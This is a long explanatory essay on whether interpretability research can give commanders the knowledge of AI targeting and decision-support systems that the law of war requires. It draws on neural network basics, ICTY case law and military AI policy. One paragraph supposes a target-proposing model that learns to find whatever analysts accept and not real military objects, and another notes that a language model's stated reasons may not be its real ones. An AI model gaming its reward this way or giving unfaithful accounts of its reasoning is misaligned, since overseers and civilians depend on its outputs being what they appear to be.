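# Can interpretability research give commanders the understanding of AI weapons that the law expects?

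## AI in weapons and targeting, and how a model can be studied

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) at many of the steps between noticing an object and striking it. Software picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks possible targets for an officer to consider, drafts summaries of intelligence reports and, in some weapons, triggers the attack itself when sensors detect something that matches a stored description. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, expects a commander to foresee and limit what a weapon will do. "Commander" here means anyone who plans, decides on or orders an attack, at any rank. But much of this software runs on models whose builders cannot explain in detail why a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability research, which studies what a model has learned and how its internal workings produce its outputs, might provide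 some of that explanation. How much it could help a commander depends on which kind of model does which job and on what it means to understand a model.

### Between detecting an object and striking it

Military planners call the sequence from detection to attack the kill chain. American doctrine divides it into six steps: find an object, fix its position, track it, target it (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage it and assess the result. AI can do work at any step. In the military news site Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general and the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The standard terms make a similar distinction. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps, whereas a decision-support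 system proposes or ranks targets or plans for people who then decide.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, explains how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. It strikes when these measurements match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of object. The person who activated it may know the profile and the area, but not which particular vehicle it will hit or exactly when.

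A weapon can find its target without AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radars and behaves predictably because its tracking function is simple. The ICRC notes that air-defence weapons also generally run on simple rule-based software. AI is involved when an image-recognition model identifies the target. The model scores camera images for a category such as "military truck", and a score above some threshold counts as a match. Most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and almost all have an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees a trend towards loosening those constraints. A military truck on a public road is harder to identify than a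 warship because farmers drive similar trucks.

Software that ranks targets sits earlier in the chain and leaves the decision to a person, at least formally. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to recognise and classify targets in large volumes of surveillance data. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines such detections with other intelligence for the staff who plan strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the system to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Each of those 20 presumably has less time for each candidate target, which makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a concern. The ICRC warns that people are particularly prone to this bias under time pressure.

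The newest AI systems in this field are language models. The Belfer Center contrasts older models, trained for one task such as image recognition, with general-purpose "foundation models" such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which users can adapt to many tasks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two military examples at the demonstration stage, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT, for command, targeting and synthesising reports. A language model returns sentences rather than the score an image-recognition model gives, so its errors take the form of plausible text. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report of this kind, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*,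 points out that it is unclear exactly how the analyst behind it had used AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

### How a network learns, and why nobody can read its rules

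Most of these systems use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer, typically after replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives. After perhaps fifty layers, the network outputs one number per category, such as 0.93 for "military truck" and 0.05 for "civilian truck". Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are useless.

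To train the network, engineers collect thousands or millions of photographs and have people label what each one shows. A program runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the label and computes the loss, a number that is large when the answer is badly wrong. The program then uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. Afterwards the engineers test the network on photographs held back from training.

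No one writes down what a military truck looks like at any point in this procedure. The code contains the arithmetic and the rule for adjusting weights, so an engineer could read every line without learning anything about trucks. Much the same code, trained on X-rays instead of aerial photographs, would produce a tumour detector. The information specific to trucks is in the weights. An ordinary image-recognition network has tens of millions of them, a large language model has hundreds of billions or more, and an individual weight rarely stands for anything a person could name. With a rule-based weapon that homes on radar, by contrast, an engineer can open the software and find the frequencies on the list.

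The procedure also does not measure why an answer is right. If the army trucks in the photographs mostly stand on dirt tracks and the civilian ones on asphalt, using the brown ground to tell them apart lowers the loss just as well as using a canvas roof, and the network may learn to use either or both.

Language models learn by the same adjustment of weights, but from text instead of pictures. At first, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the model further to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Its output also depends on the instructions and documents a user gives it, so two staffs using the same model can get quite different behaviour from it.

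Because the rules are hidden in the weights, it is hard to tell in advance where they will stop working. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how performance can drop quickly under such a shift, even when the change would seem irrelevant to a human observer. They imagine a targeting model trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits the model more closely to the European test setting, and it gets worse in tropical terrain, even though its training data included that terrain. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites a report that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather but only 30 per cent of the time in snow. These figures are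 second-hand and two years old, so they are a poor guide to Maven today. Still, a commander would want to know beforehand if a change of weather could halve a system's accuracy.

### Three ways of knowing a model

Testers can find the effect of snow without looking inside the network, by running pictures of tanks in snow through the model and counting how many it recognises. This is evaluation, which means measuring a model's or weapon's behaviour by giving it inputs and scoring what it does. The false-alarm rate, the share of civilian objects that a system wrongly identifies as military, is a particularly important score for civilians. If testers show a model 1,000 civilian trucks and it labels 30 of them military, the rate is 3 per cent. That figure holds for trucks, light and terrain like those in the test. Evaluation alone gives little help in judging how far it applies to other conditions,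 because it does not show what the model was responding to when it got the other 970 right.

The mechanistic branch of interpretability research traces a model's internal features and the causal steps between them. For example, a researcher studying a network that recognizes military trucks might record the numbers inside it while it processes thousands of pictures, and notice that one pattern of activity appears whenever a canvas roof is in view. This is only a correlation, so the researcher then suppresses the pattern, leaves the picture unchanged, and checks whether the score for "military truck" drops. If it does, the network was using the canvas roof or something that goes with it. If the score drops only when the researcher suppresses a pattern for dirt tracks, there is reason to distrust the network on asphalt before anyone has tested it there. Such findings take time and skilled people,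 and they usually cover only part of what a model does.

An explanation, by contrast, is an account shown to the user of why a model produced a particular output, such as a coloured patch over the part of an image that supposedly mattered, or a sentence beneath a proposed target. It may not match how the model produced the output. People can also be wrong about the causes of their own choices. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) recounts an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. When they gave their reasons, presumably sincerely, they mentioned the box or their mother's habits but never the word pair.

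Kovite, a military lawyer, concluded from this that a machine that explained itself properly could leave commanders better informed than they are now, since soldiers cannot reliably report their own reasoning either. The argument works only if the machine's explanation is faithful, and Kovite quotes a warning from researchers in the Pentagon's programme on explainable AI, who thought it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. The problem is worse with language models. When an officer asks one why it proposed a target, it generates the answer the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in its training guarantees that the stated reason was the real one.

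### Two opposed claims

The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz thinks that human oversight of AI weapons fails unless people can examine how the systems work internally. In *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Maoz (2026) attacked the common reassurance that a person will approve each use of force. The article describes the debate over human approval as a distraction from an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what an overseer can understand before a weapon is fired. Maoz proposes research to make a system's intentions readable, using mechanistic interpretability and methods that neuroscientists developed to study intention in people.

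"Intention" need not imply a mind here. Suppose developers train a model to propose targets and reward it whenever analysts accept a proposal. It may learn to find military objects, or it may learn to find whatever analysts tend to accept. Both lead to the same proposals as long as the analysts are right, and an officer who checks proposals one at a time can't tell which the model has learned. Something like this seems to be the strongest reading of Maoz's worry, and it holds even if machines can't properly be said to have intentions.

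*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, does find it misguided. A thermostat does not want the room to be warm, the respondent observes, and a model that fails on stale or unfamiliar inputs has an engineering fault that testers can measure. Soldiers have always used devices they know only by performance. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile need not understand its guidance algorithm; she has to know what the missile can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use. AI should meet the same standard, and the way to get there is to split a targeting process into small components, publish error rates for each, and require every component to beat the human staff at the same task. One such component might do nothing except flag reference data that is older than the target's last confirmed status. The respondent has in mind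 the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a preliminary military investigation put down to outdated intelligence. (The reply takes it for granted that a model helped select the school. Keating still treated Maven's part in it as an open question in October 2026.)

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. The respondent calls mechanistic interpretability probably the most important applied safety research in AI, but would not make a commander's approval wait for it. They disagree about whether measured performance is enough to act on. The Tomahawk comparison is good but incomplete, because although the officer does not know the guidance algorithm, the engineers who wrote it do, and they can tell the testers which conditions are likely to disrupt it. Nobody starts with that knowledge of a trained network.

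### A munition and its assistant

In an invented example, a brigade wants to cut an enemy's supply route, which runs along roads that civilian trucks also use. It has a munition that circles over a defined area, here four kilometres by three, for up to forty minutes and attacks military trucks. The munition's camera feeds an image-recognition network, which its developer trained mostly on aerial photographs taken in summer. When the network's score for "military truck" passes 0.9, the munition dives at the vehicle without waiting for approval, though an operator can call it off as long as the radio link holds.

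The rectangle comes from a second model, a language-model assistant that processes patrol reports, intercepted messages and notes on drone footage. It proposes an area and an hour, with a paragraph of reasons. The commander reads the paragraph, accepts or changes the proposal and orders the launch. The munition is an autonomous weapon system and the assistant is a decision-support system, so a single attack depends on both.

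An error by the assistant can lead the munition to attack civilians even when its network performs as it did in testing. Suppose the network's false-alarm rate is 3 per cent, and the assistant relies on a three-week-old report that the road is empty of civilians and overlooks a newer one about a market. If 200 civilian lorries cross the rectangle while the munition is overhead, the network will on average mistake six of them for military trucks, and the munition may dive at any of those six. The LessWrong respondent would want to know how often the assistant overlooks newer reports, and what the false-alarm rate is in the current season. Maoz would want to know what the assistant was in effect selecting for when it chose that rectangle, since the paragraph of reasons may not reveal it.

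## What the law of war expects a commander to know

A commander cannot obey several of the rules in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks, without knowing certain things about the weapon. For instance, a commander needs some basis for estimating civilian harm to follow the rule against attacks that will probably cause too much of it. No treaty explicitly requires commanders to understand their weapons, and Additional Protocol I, whose drafters had bombs and shells in mind, does not mention software, error rates or explanations. We can therefore work out what the brigade commander must know about the munition and its assistant by going through the rules and identifying the information needed to follow each one.

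### Rules that presuppose knowledge

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include those using a means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The brigade commander's order covers a type of object inside a rectangle, and nobody has to have seen a particular truck there. The attack therefore singles out military objectives only to the extent that the network can tell army trucks from civilian ones on that road and in that season. A commander who does not know whether it can do so cannot say that the attack is directed at military objectives. States ask a similar question about a weapon in general in the legal review that Article 36 requires before they adopt it, and the commander has to ask it again about the particular road.

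Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and presumably a farmer's lorry. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps besieged Sarajevo. In the 2003 trial judgement, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, the judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is unreasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. They applied the same test to objects. On this reading, a remote possibility of error does not forbid an attack, but the attacker must reasonably believe the target is military.

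A score above 0.9 from the munition's network does not make it reasonable. The score is the result of a calculation on an image, and it does not mean that nine in ten such vehicles are military. That proportion also depends on the traffic. Suppose the network recognises a share *d* of military trucks and has a false-alarm rate *f*, and that *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles cross the rectangle. The share of its matches that are really military is then

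*dM* / (*dM* + *fC*).

The network recognises 90 per cent of army trucks and has a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent for civilian lorries. If four army trucks and 200 civilian lorries use the road, it produces on average 3.6 correct matches and 6 false ones, so only about 38 per cent of its matches are military. If a convoy of 40 army trucks uses the same road at night among ten civilian lorries, the share rises above 99 per cent. The munition and its threshold are the same in both cases, but only in the second could the commander reasonably believe that whatever it dives at will be an army truck. The commander therefore needs an estimate of the traffic as well as a false-alarm rate, and in this example the estimate comes from the assistant's three-week-old report of an empty road.

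The precautions in Article 57(2) bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. They must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend it.

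When a machine picks the vehicle, the commander cannot verify the target by looking at it, because the truck has not yet arrived. The commander can only establish beforehand that the network is good enough for that place and hour and that the assistant has used current reports. If the brigade also has a missile whose operator watches a video feed until impact, the commander choosing the means of attack needs to know how often each weapon hits the wrong vehicle to decide which would spare more civilians. Under Article 57(3), when several targets would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, which here might be a bridge on the same route that nobody crosses at night.

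The same figures give a rough estimate of the expected harm. Each munition dives once, so if the brigade launches five into the daytime traffic and each hits a different vehicle, they will on average destroy about three civilian lorries and two army trucks. The commander must add the harm to people in and around those lorries, including anyone at the market, and weigh the total against the enemy's loss of two trucks. The Protocol sets no ratio for this comparison, but a commander cannot make it without the figures.

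The duty to cancel an attack assumes that somebody is watching and would recognise a reason to cancel. An artillery shell is in the air for a minute or so and can't be called back, so most of the assessment has to happen before firing. The munition circles for up to forty minutes, long enough for a market to open. While the radio link holds, the operator can act on new information. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, the commander knows at launch that the original assessment will have to remain true for the whole flight. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list as an open question how far ahead of an attack the law allows such assessments. Forty minutes seems defensible on a desert track that drones have watched for a week, but much less so on a road to a town.

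### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel and India have not joined it. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as obligatory. The judges in the ICTY's Galić case called the ban on indiscriminate attacks a well-established customary rule for all armed conflicts. The duty to take precautions is Rule 15 in the ICRC's study of customary law, and *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide by the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, cites that rule as clear authority for the duty. The American government accepts that it must distinguish military from civilian targets, take feasible precautions and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm.

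The rule for cases of doubt has been more disputed. For years the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. That wording differs from the Protocol's, and lawyers can argue over how much information overcomes the presumption. The difference is small for a commander deciding what to find out about a targeting model, because both versions depend on what the available information supports.

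### The reasonable commander

Article 57 requires feasible precautions, which states generally take to mean those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A platoon leader under fire can check less than a staff that has planned for a week. But combat pressure is a better excuse for not knowing about the target than for not knowing about the weapon. The brigade may have owned the munition for two years, and combat did not prevent anyone from asking during that time where the images used to test it came from.

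In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, Boutin (2021) distinguishes commanders from the operators who fire the weapons. Commanders can request a system's technical specifications and assess its reliability before deciding to deploy it. Operators often have little control, and Boutin thinks nobody can expect them to supervise a complex data-driven system meaningfully. Boutin also writes that a commander who neglects to find out how a system performs may be responsible for the results.

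Courts judge a commander's decision by what the commander could know when making it. This principle, which lawyers call the Rendulic Rule, goes back to the Hostages trial of 1947–48, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried several German generals. Lothar Rendulic, one of the generals, had ordered devastation across Finnmark, in northern Norway, during a retreat in which he wrongly believed Soviet forces were pursuing him. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

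The Galić judges set a more demanding standard for excessive harm than that rule, which taken alone might seem to reward ignorance. They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. This standard still excludes hindsight. The ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), notes that the rule concerns "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, and cites Germany's declaration on ratifying the Protocol that judges must not rely on hindsight. In one shelling incident, half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive harm to civilians.

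Neither case settles what counts as available when the missing information is in a developer's files. Rendulic was mistaken about the enemy's movements, which he could not look up. But if a network was trained mostly on summer photographs, the attacker's own side has that information, and a commander might get it with one email. A commander who uses the munition over snow without asking about winter performance would find it hard to appear "reasonably well-informed". The developer might refuse to answer, but the commander could then take the refusal into account.

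All the ICTY's cases were criminal trials. The Galić judges held that recklessness, meaning acceptance of a possible result, could make an attack on civilians wilful, but negligence could not. The duties in Article 57 are broader, and a commander can breach them by failing to take feasible precautions without committing a crime. An acquittal therefore does not show that the commander knew enough.

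### Rockets on Zagreb, shells on Knin

Two other ICTY cases depended on how inaccurate a weapon was, and they are probably the closest the case law comes to a ruling on error rates. In May 1995 Milan Martić, president of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb on two successive days. The attacks killed seven people and injured 214. The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket that opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the target area and scatters bomblets over about two hectares. Each bomblet releases pellets that can kill within ten metres.

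According to the ICTY's trial judgement in the Martić case (2007), the Orkan's accuracy depends on distance. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres, a rocket can stray by about 1,000 metres in any direction, and the crews fired from between 47 and 51 kilometres away. The judges concluded that the Orkan was "incapable of hitting specific targets" at this range. Jožef Poje, an expert witness, thought it would have been easy to work out the consequences of firing the weapon, but allowed that not everyone was familiar with them. The judges found that those involved knew its effects by the first day, and that after that day's press coverage nobody could have been in doubt before the second attack. They inferred from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully attacked civilians.

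The judges asked how far the rockets scattered at that distance and whether Martić knew this. They did not need to ask why an unguided rocket drifts. Their finding depended on the range, so it might have been different for a shorter shot.

Artillery under the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995, and the judges at his trial had to decide whether it had aimed at military targets there. They had no sound figure for the artillery's margin of error, so they adopted one of 200 metres. They counted a shell that landed within that distance of a legitimate target as aimed at it, and one that landed further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

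The ICTY's appeals judgement (2012) sets out the testimony from which the trial judges had worked:

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | up to 55 m in range from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | about 70 to 75 m in distance and 15 m along the axis |
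| Andrew Leslie, UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | within 400 m acceptable for a first shot |

None of them had proposed 200 metres. Two calculations from Konings's evidence come somewhere near it. Adding his highest figures for muzzle velocity, wind, air temperature and air density, 60 metres each, to the 55 metres gives 295 metres. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the usual formula, √(55² + 4 × 60²), gives about 132 metres. But the trial judgement contains neither calculation, and Konings was describing a different gun, firing from little more than half the distance at which the Croatian guns fired on Knin.

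All five appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre margin. The trial judges had linked it to no evidence and had applied it to all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres, the rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns, and nobody had made findings about the wind. The prosecution defended 200 metres as a maximum that was generous to Gotovina, but the appeals judges replied that the trial judges had not justified it that way. By three votes to two, the appeals judges then held that, without a reliable margin, they could not exclude the possibility that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target, and they overturned the convictions. Judges Agius and Pocar dissented, and critics complained that the majority had treated the failure of the margin as decisive when it should have weighed all the evidence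 together.

### From metres to error rates

The ICTY appeals judges in *Gotovina* did not endorse any error rate as tolerable, so a developer cannot cite the case to show that a 1 per cent rate is acceptable. tportal's *Gotovina defence*, a Croatian news report, quotes the general's lawyers as arguing that, with a 400-metre margin, only 13 of at least 1,205 shells had landed too far away, and that an error rate of 1 per cent could not prove an unlawful attack. The judges noted that the prosecution had not rebutted the figure of 13, but they said in a footnote that they took no position on whether using weapons with specific ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts.

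The need to know where a figure comes from does carry over to AI. If a developer reports a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent but cannot say which vehicles, roads and weather the test included, the commander cannot tell whether the rate applies to tomorrow's attack. If the weapon then struck a bus, neither an investigator nor the commander could show whether it had performed as expected. Martić also shows that knowledge accumulates. After one munition has dived at a bus, a commander who launches another in the same conditions can no longer rely on the test report alone.

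Artillery is a poor guide to AI weapons in other respects. The defence in Gotovina counted misses per shell fired, while a false-alarm rate counts mistakes per civilian object seen. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent therefore means about fifty false matches on a road with 5,000 civilian vehicles, rather than one miss in a hundred shots. The mistakes also happen in different places. Most stray shells land near the objective, so a commander can protect civilians by keeping the aim point a safe distance from them. But a munition that mistakes a bus for an army truck hits the bus precisely, and the bus may be three kilometres from the nearest soldier.

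An artillery officer who knows how shells scatter at 15 and at 25 kilometres can estimate the scatter at 20, because it grows regularly with distance. A neural network's performance is not guaranteed to change so regularly. Maven's success rate with tanks reportedly halved in snow, which suggests how abrupt a change can be. A network's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it confuses one model of dairy lorry with a military truck, it may do so every time one passes, so its average error rate over all lorries is a poor guide to the risk to a village with a dairy. An enemy who learns what makes the network identify a target can also provoke mistakes, but has no such control over how shells scatter.

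The analogy fits the assistant even less well. The assistant outputs a rectangle and a paragraph of reasons, and the rectangle has no margin of error in metres. It may be exactly where the assistant selected and still be wrong because the assistant did not account for the report about the market.

### Foresight of effects or insight into the mechanism

Maoz and the LessWrong respondent disagree over whether a commander needs to see inside a system or only to know how well it performs, and a similar question arises in law. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac conclude that lawful use of an autonomous weapon system requires the ability to foresee its effects reliably, to limit them, and to trace them back to the people responsible. If nobody can sufficiently foresee how a weapon will behave, they think its use would most likely be unlawful. However, they find no general answer in IHL to how people and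 machines should share the work.

States and experts disagree about whether IHL requires humans to make the evaluations it calls for. Some hold that IHL regulates effects, so armed forces may use any combination of humans and machines as long as neither the anticipated nor the actual effects are unlawful. Some military lawyers accordingly read Article 57 as requiring an analysis that either a person or a machine could complete, and expect that machines may one day do it as well as people. Others hold that the law also requires humans to make the evaluations. They can point to the wording of Article 57, which is addressed to "those who plan or decide", and to the difficulty of imagining a machine that bears an obligation.

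Whether the law requires human judgment or only acceptable effects is a separate question from whether commanders need interpretability, though people often treat the two as one. Someone who insists that a human being must weigh civilian harm against military advantage can still accept that person using a table of test results, as artillery officers do. Someone who cares only about effects may also want to look inside the network, because that is the easiest way to predict them.

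In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks given at an international Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) comes closer to requiring insight, saying that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be morally and legally responsible for deploying it. How demanding this standard is depends on what counts as "enough". Conroy also asks that people understand the parameters of a weapon's autonomous functions and can vouch for its behaviour once it is beyond their reach, which sounds more like knowing its operating limits than tracing the features in a network. Conroy warns that "predictability" is open to interpretation, and that how much of it is enough probably varies with the decision-maker and the military objective.

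The text of the Protocol suggests that commanders need to foresee a weapon's effects. Its rules concern where an attack is directed, whether its effects can be limited and what harm to expect, and none of them mentions how a weapon produces its results. Martić's conviction rested on a figure for the weapon's dispersion, which is a measure of its effects. A duty to understand the inside of a neural network would be hard to derive from these provisions. Such a duty would also prevent commanders from relying on human intelligence officers, because commanders don't examine their brains either.

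Understanding how a weapon works matters for a more practical reason, which is that a commander can't foresee its effects without grounds to expect that it will perform in the attack as it has before. For a shell, physics provides those grounds. For a trained network, the commander's side can test it in the conditions of the attack, find out what it responds to and judge whether that will still be present, or use it only in conditions that the tests covered. Interpretability offers the second of these ways to meet the duty, and it becomes more valuable as the war moves further from the conditions tested. If none of the three is possible, the commander has to use something other than the network.

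### The six questions

Together, the rules and cases raise six questions about any AI system used in an attack. The commander needs the answers before deciding, but someone else can work them out from the technical data.

1. What will the system treat as a target, and how often will it be wrong? This follows from the duty to direct attacks at military objectives and from the rules on doubt. For a decision-support system such as the brigade's assistant, the question is what it will propose, and how often it will propose something that is not a military objective or overlook a report that would have ruled it out.

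2. In which conditions does that answer hold? The Orkan's inaccuracy depended on its range, and the 200-metre margin failed partly because the judges had applied it to different towns without adjustment. For the munition, the relevant conditions include season, light, terrain and the local mix of vehicles. For the assistant, they include the language and age of the reports it receives.

3. Where, for how long and how many times may the system strike? Article 51(4) requires that the attacker be able to limit a weapon's effects. The brigade's limits are its rectangle, the munition's flight time and one strike for each munition launched.

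4. What civilian harm should the commander expect? Article 57 calls for an estimate before the attack, and a false-alarm rate yields one only in combination with the number of civilians likely to be present.

5. How will a failure show itself, and can anyone stop the system? A munition that is about to dive at a bus behaves just as it would above an army truck, so the operator needs a view of the target, enough time to react and a working radio link.

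6. Which warning signs oblige the commander to act? The duty to cancel or suspend begins when a problem becomes apparent, and Martić's second day of rockets shows how judges treat someone who carries on after seeing the results of the first. For the brigade, the signs might be early snow, a software update since the last test, a drone picture of market stalls inside the rectangle, or a single strike on the wrong lorry.

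## What military policy and the Geneva talks add

Several governments have stated what their personnel should understand about military AI, which the treaties never do. Diplomats in Geneva have spent three years drafting common language on autonomous weapons. These texts are not equally binding. A directive from the brigade commander's ministry is an order, while a political declaration is a government promise that no court will enforce. The September 2026 Geneva report creates no legal duties, although parts of its wording may reappear in a later agreement.

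### Orders and promises

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must train both groups to understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including those an enemy creates. If a weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for input. An American officer in the brigade commander's position could cite the directive to get answers to most of the six questions.

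The directive may change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. By late September the government had not published a new version.

The assistant that proposes the rectangle is not a weapon, so the directive's rules for weapons do not obviously cover it. The Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020 cover it because they apply to all of the department's AI. The traceability principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Auditors must be able to examine its data sources and design documents. An officer relying on this principle could ask which reports the assistant's developers had tested it on.

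NATO's 2021 AI strategy combines explainability and traceability in a single principle, under which applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". It does not specify who has to understand them. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more specific and lists what a person may need to know about a system, such as its purpose, the environment it suits, when it should not be used and how it fails. The policy acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and it requires that auditors be able to examine either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally accountable. Since auditing outputs is a form of evaluation, a good test record might meet this requirement. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, turns the British principles into mandatory instructions.

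The United States also launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who should understand what |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | Commanders and operators: the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy |
| US traceability principle | The US Department of Defense | Relevant personnel: the technology, its development and its operation |
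| NATO explainability and traceability | NATO and its members, politically | Nobody specified: applications should be appropriately understandable |
| UK principle of understanding, with JSP 936 | The UK Ministry of Defence and its personnel; suppliers through their contracts | Relevant individuals: AI systems and their outputs |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, politically | Personnel who use a system or approve its use: its capabilities and limitations |

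Most of these texts use the word "appropriate" or something similar. That is reasonable, since a mechanic, a pilot and a general need to know different things, but it lets each ministry decide how much is enough. None of the texts sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests. However, the Political Declaration's training clause covers people who approve a system's use as well as those who operate it, so the brigade commander cannot rely entirely on the crew that launches the munition to understand it.

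China set out its own criteria in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, which described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. The brigade's munition would then be acceptable because an operator can call it off, no matter how poorly people understood its network. The last characteristic concerns foresight, but only for weapons that keep learning in the field.

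### From "understood" to "predictable"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters during the March session, described the task as agreeing on a non-binding text by consensus among 128 states. In practice, consensus gives each state a veto.

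The *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), contained two clauses that bear on what a commander must know. One prohibited the use of such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. The other recommended that states use testing, including realistic simulations, and training for operators and the chain of command to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

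Other clauses in the draft addressed most of the rest of the six questions. Under these clauses, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The draft did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable".

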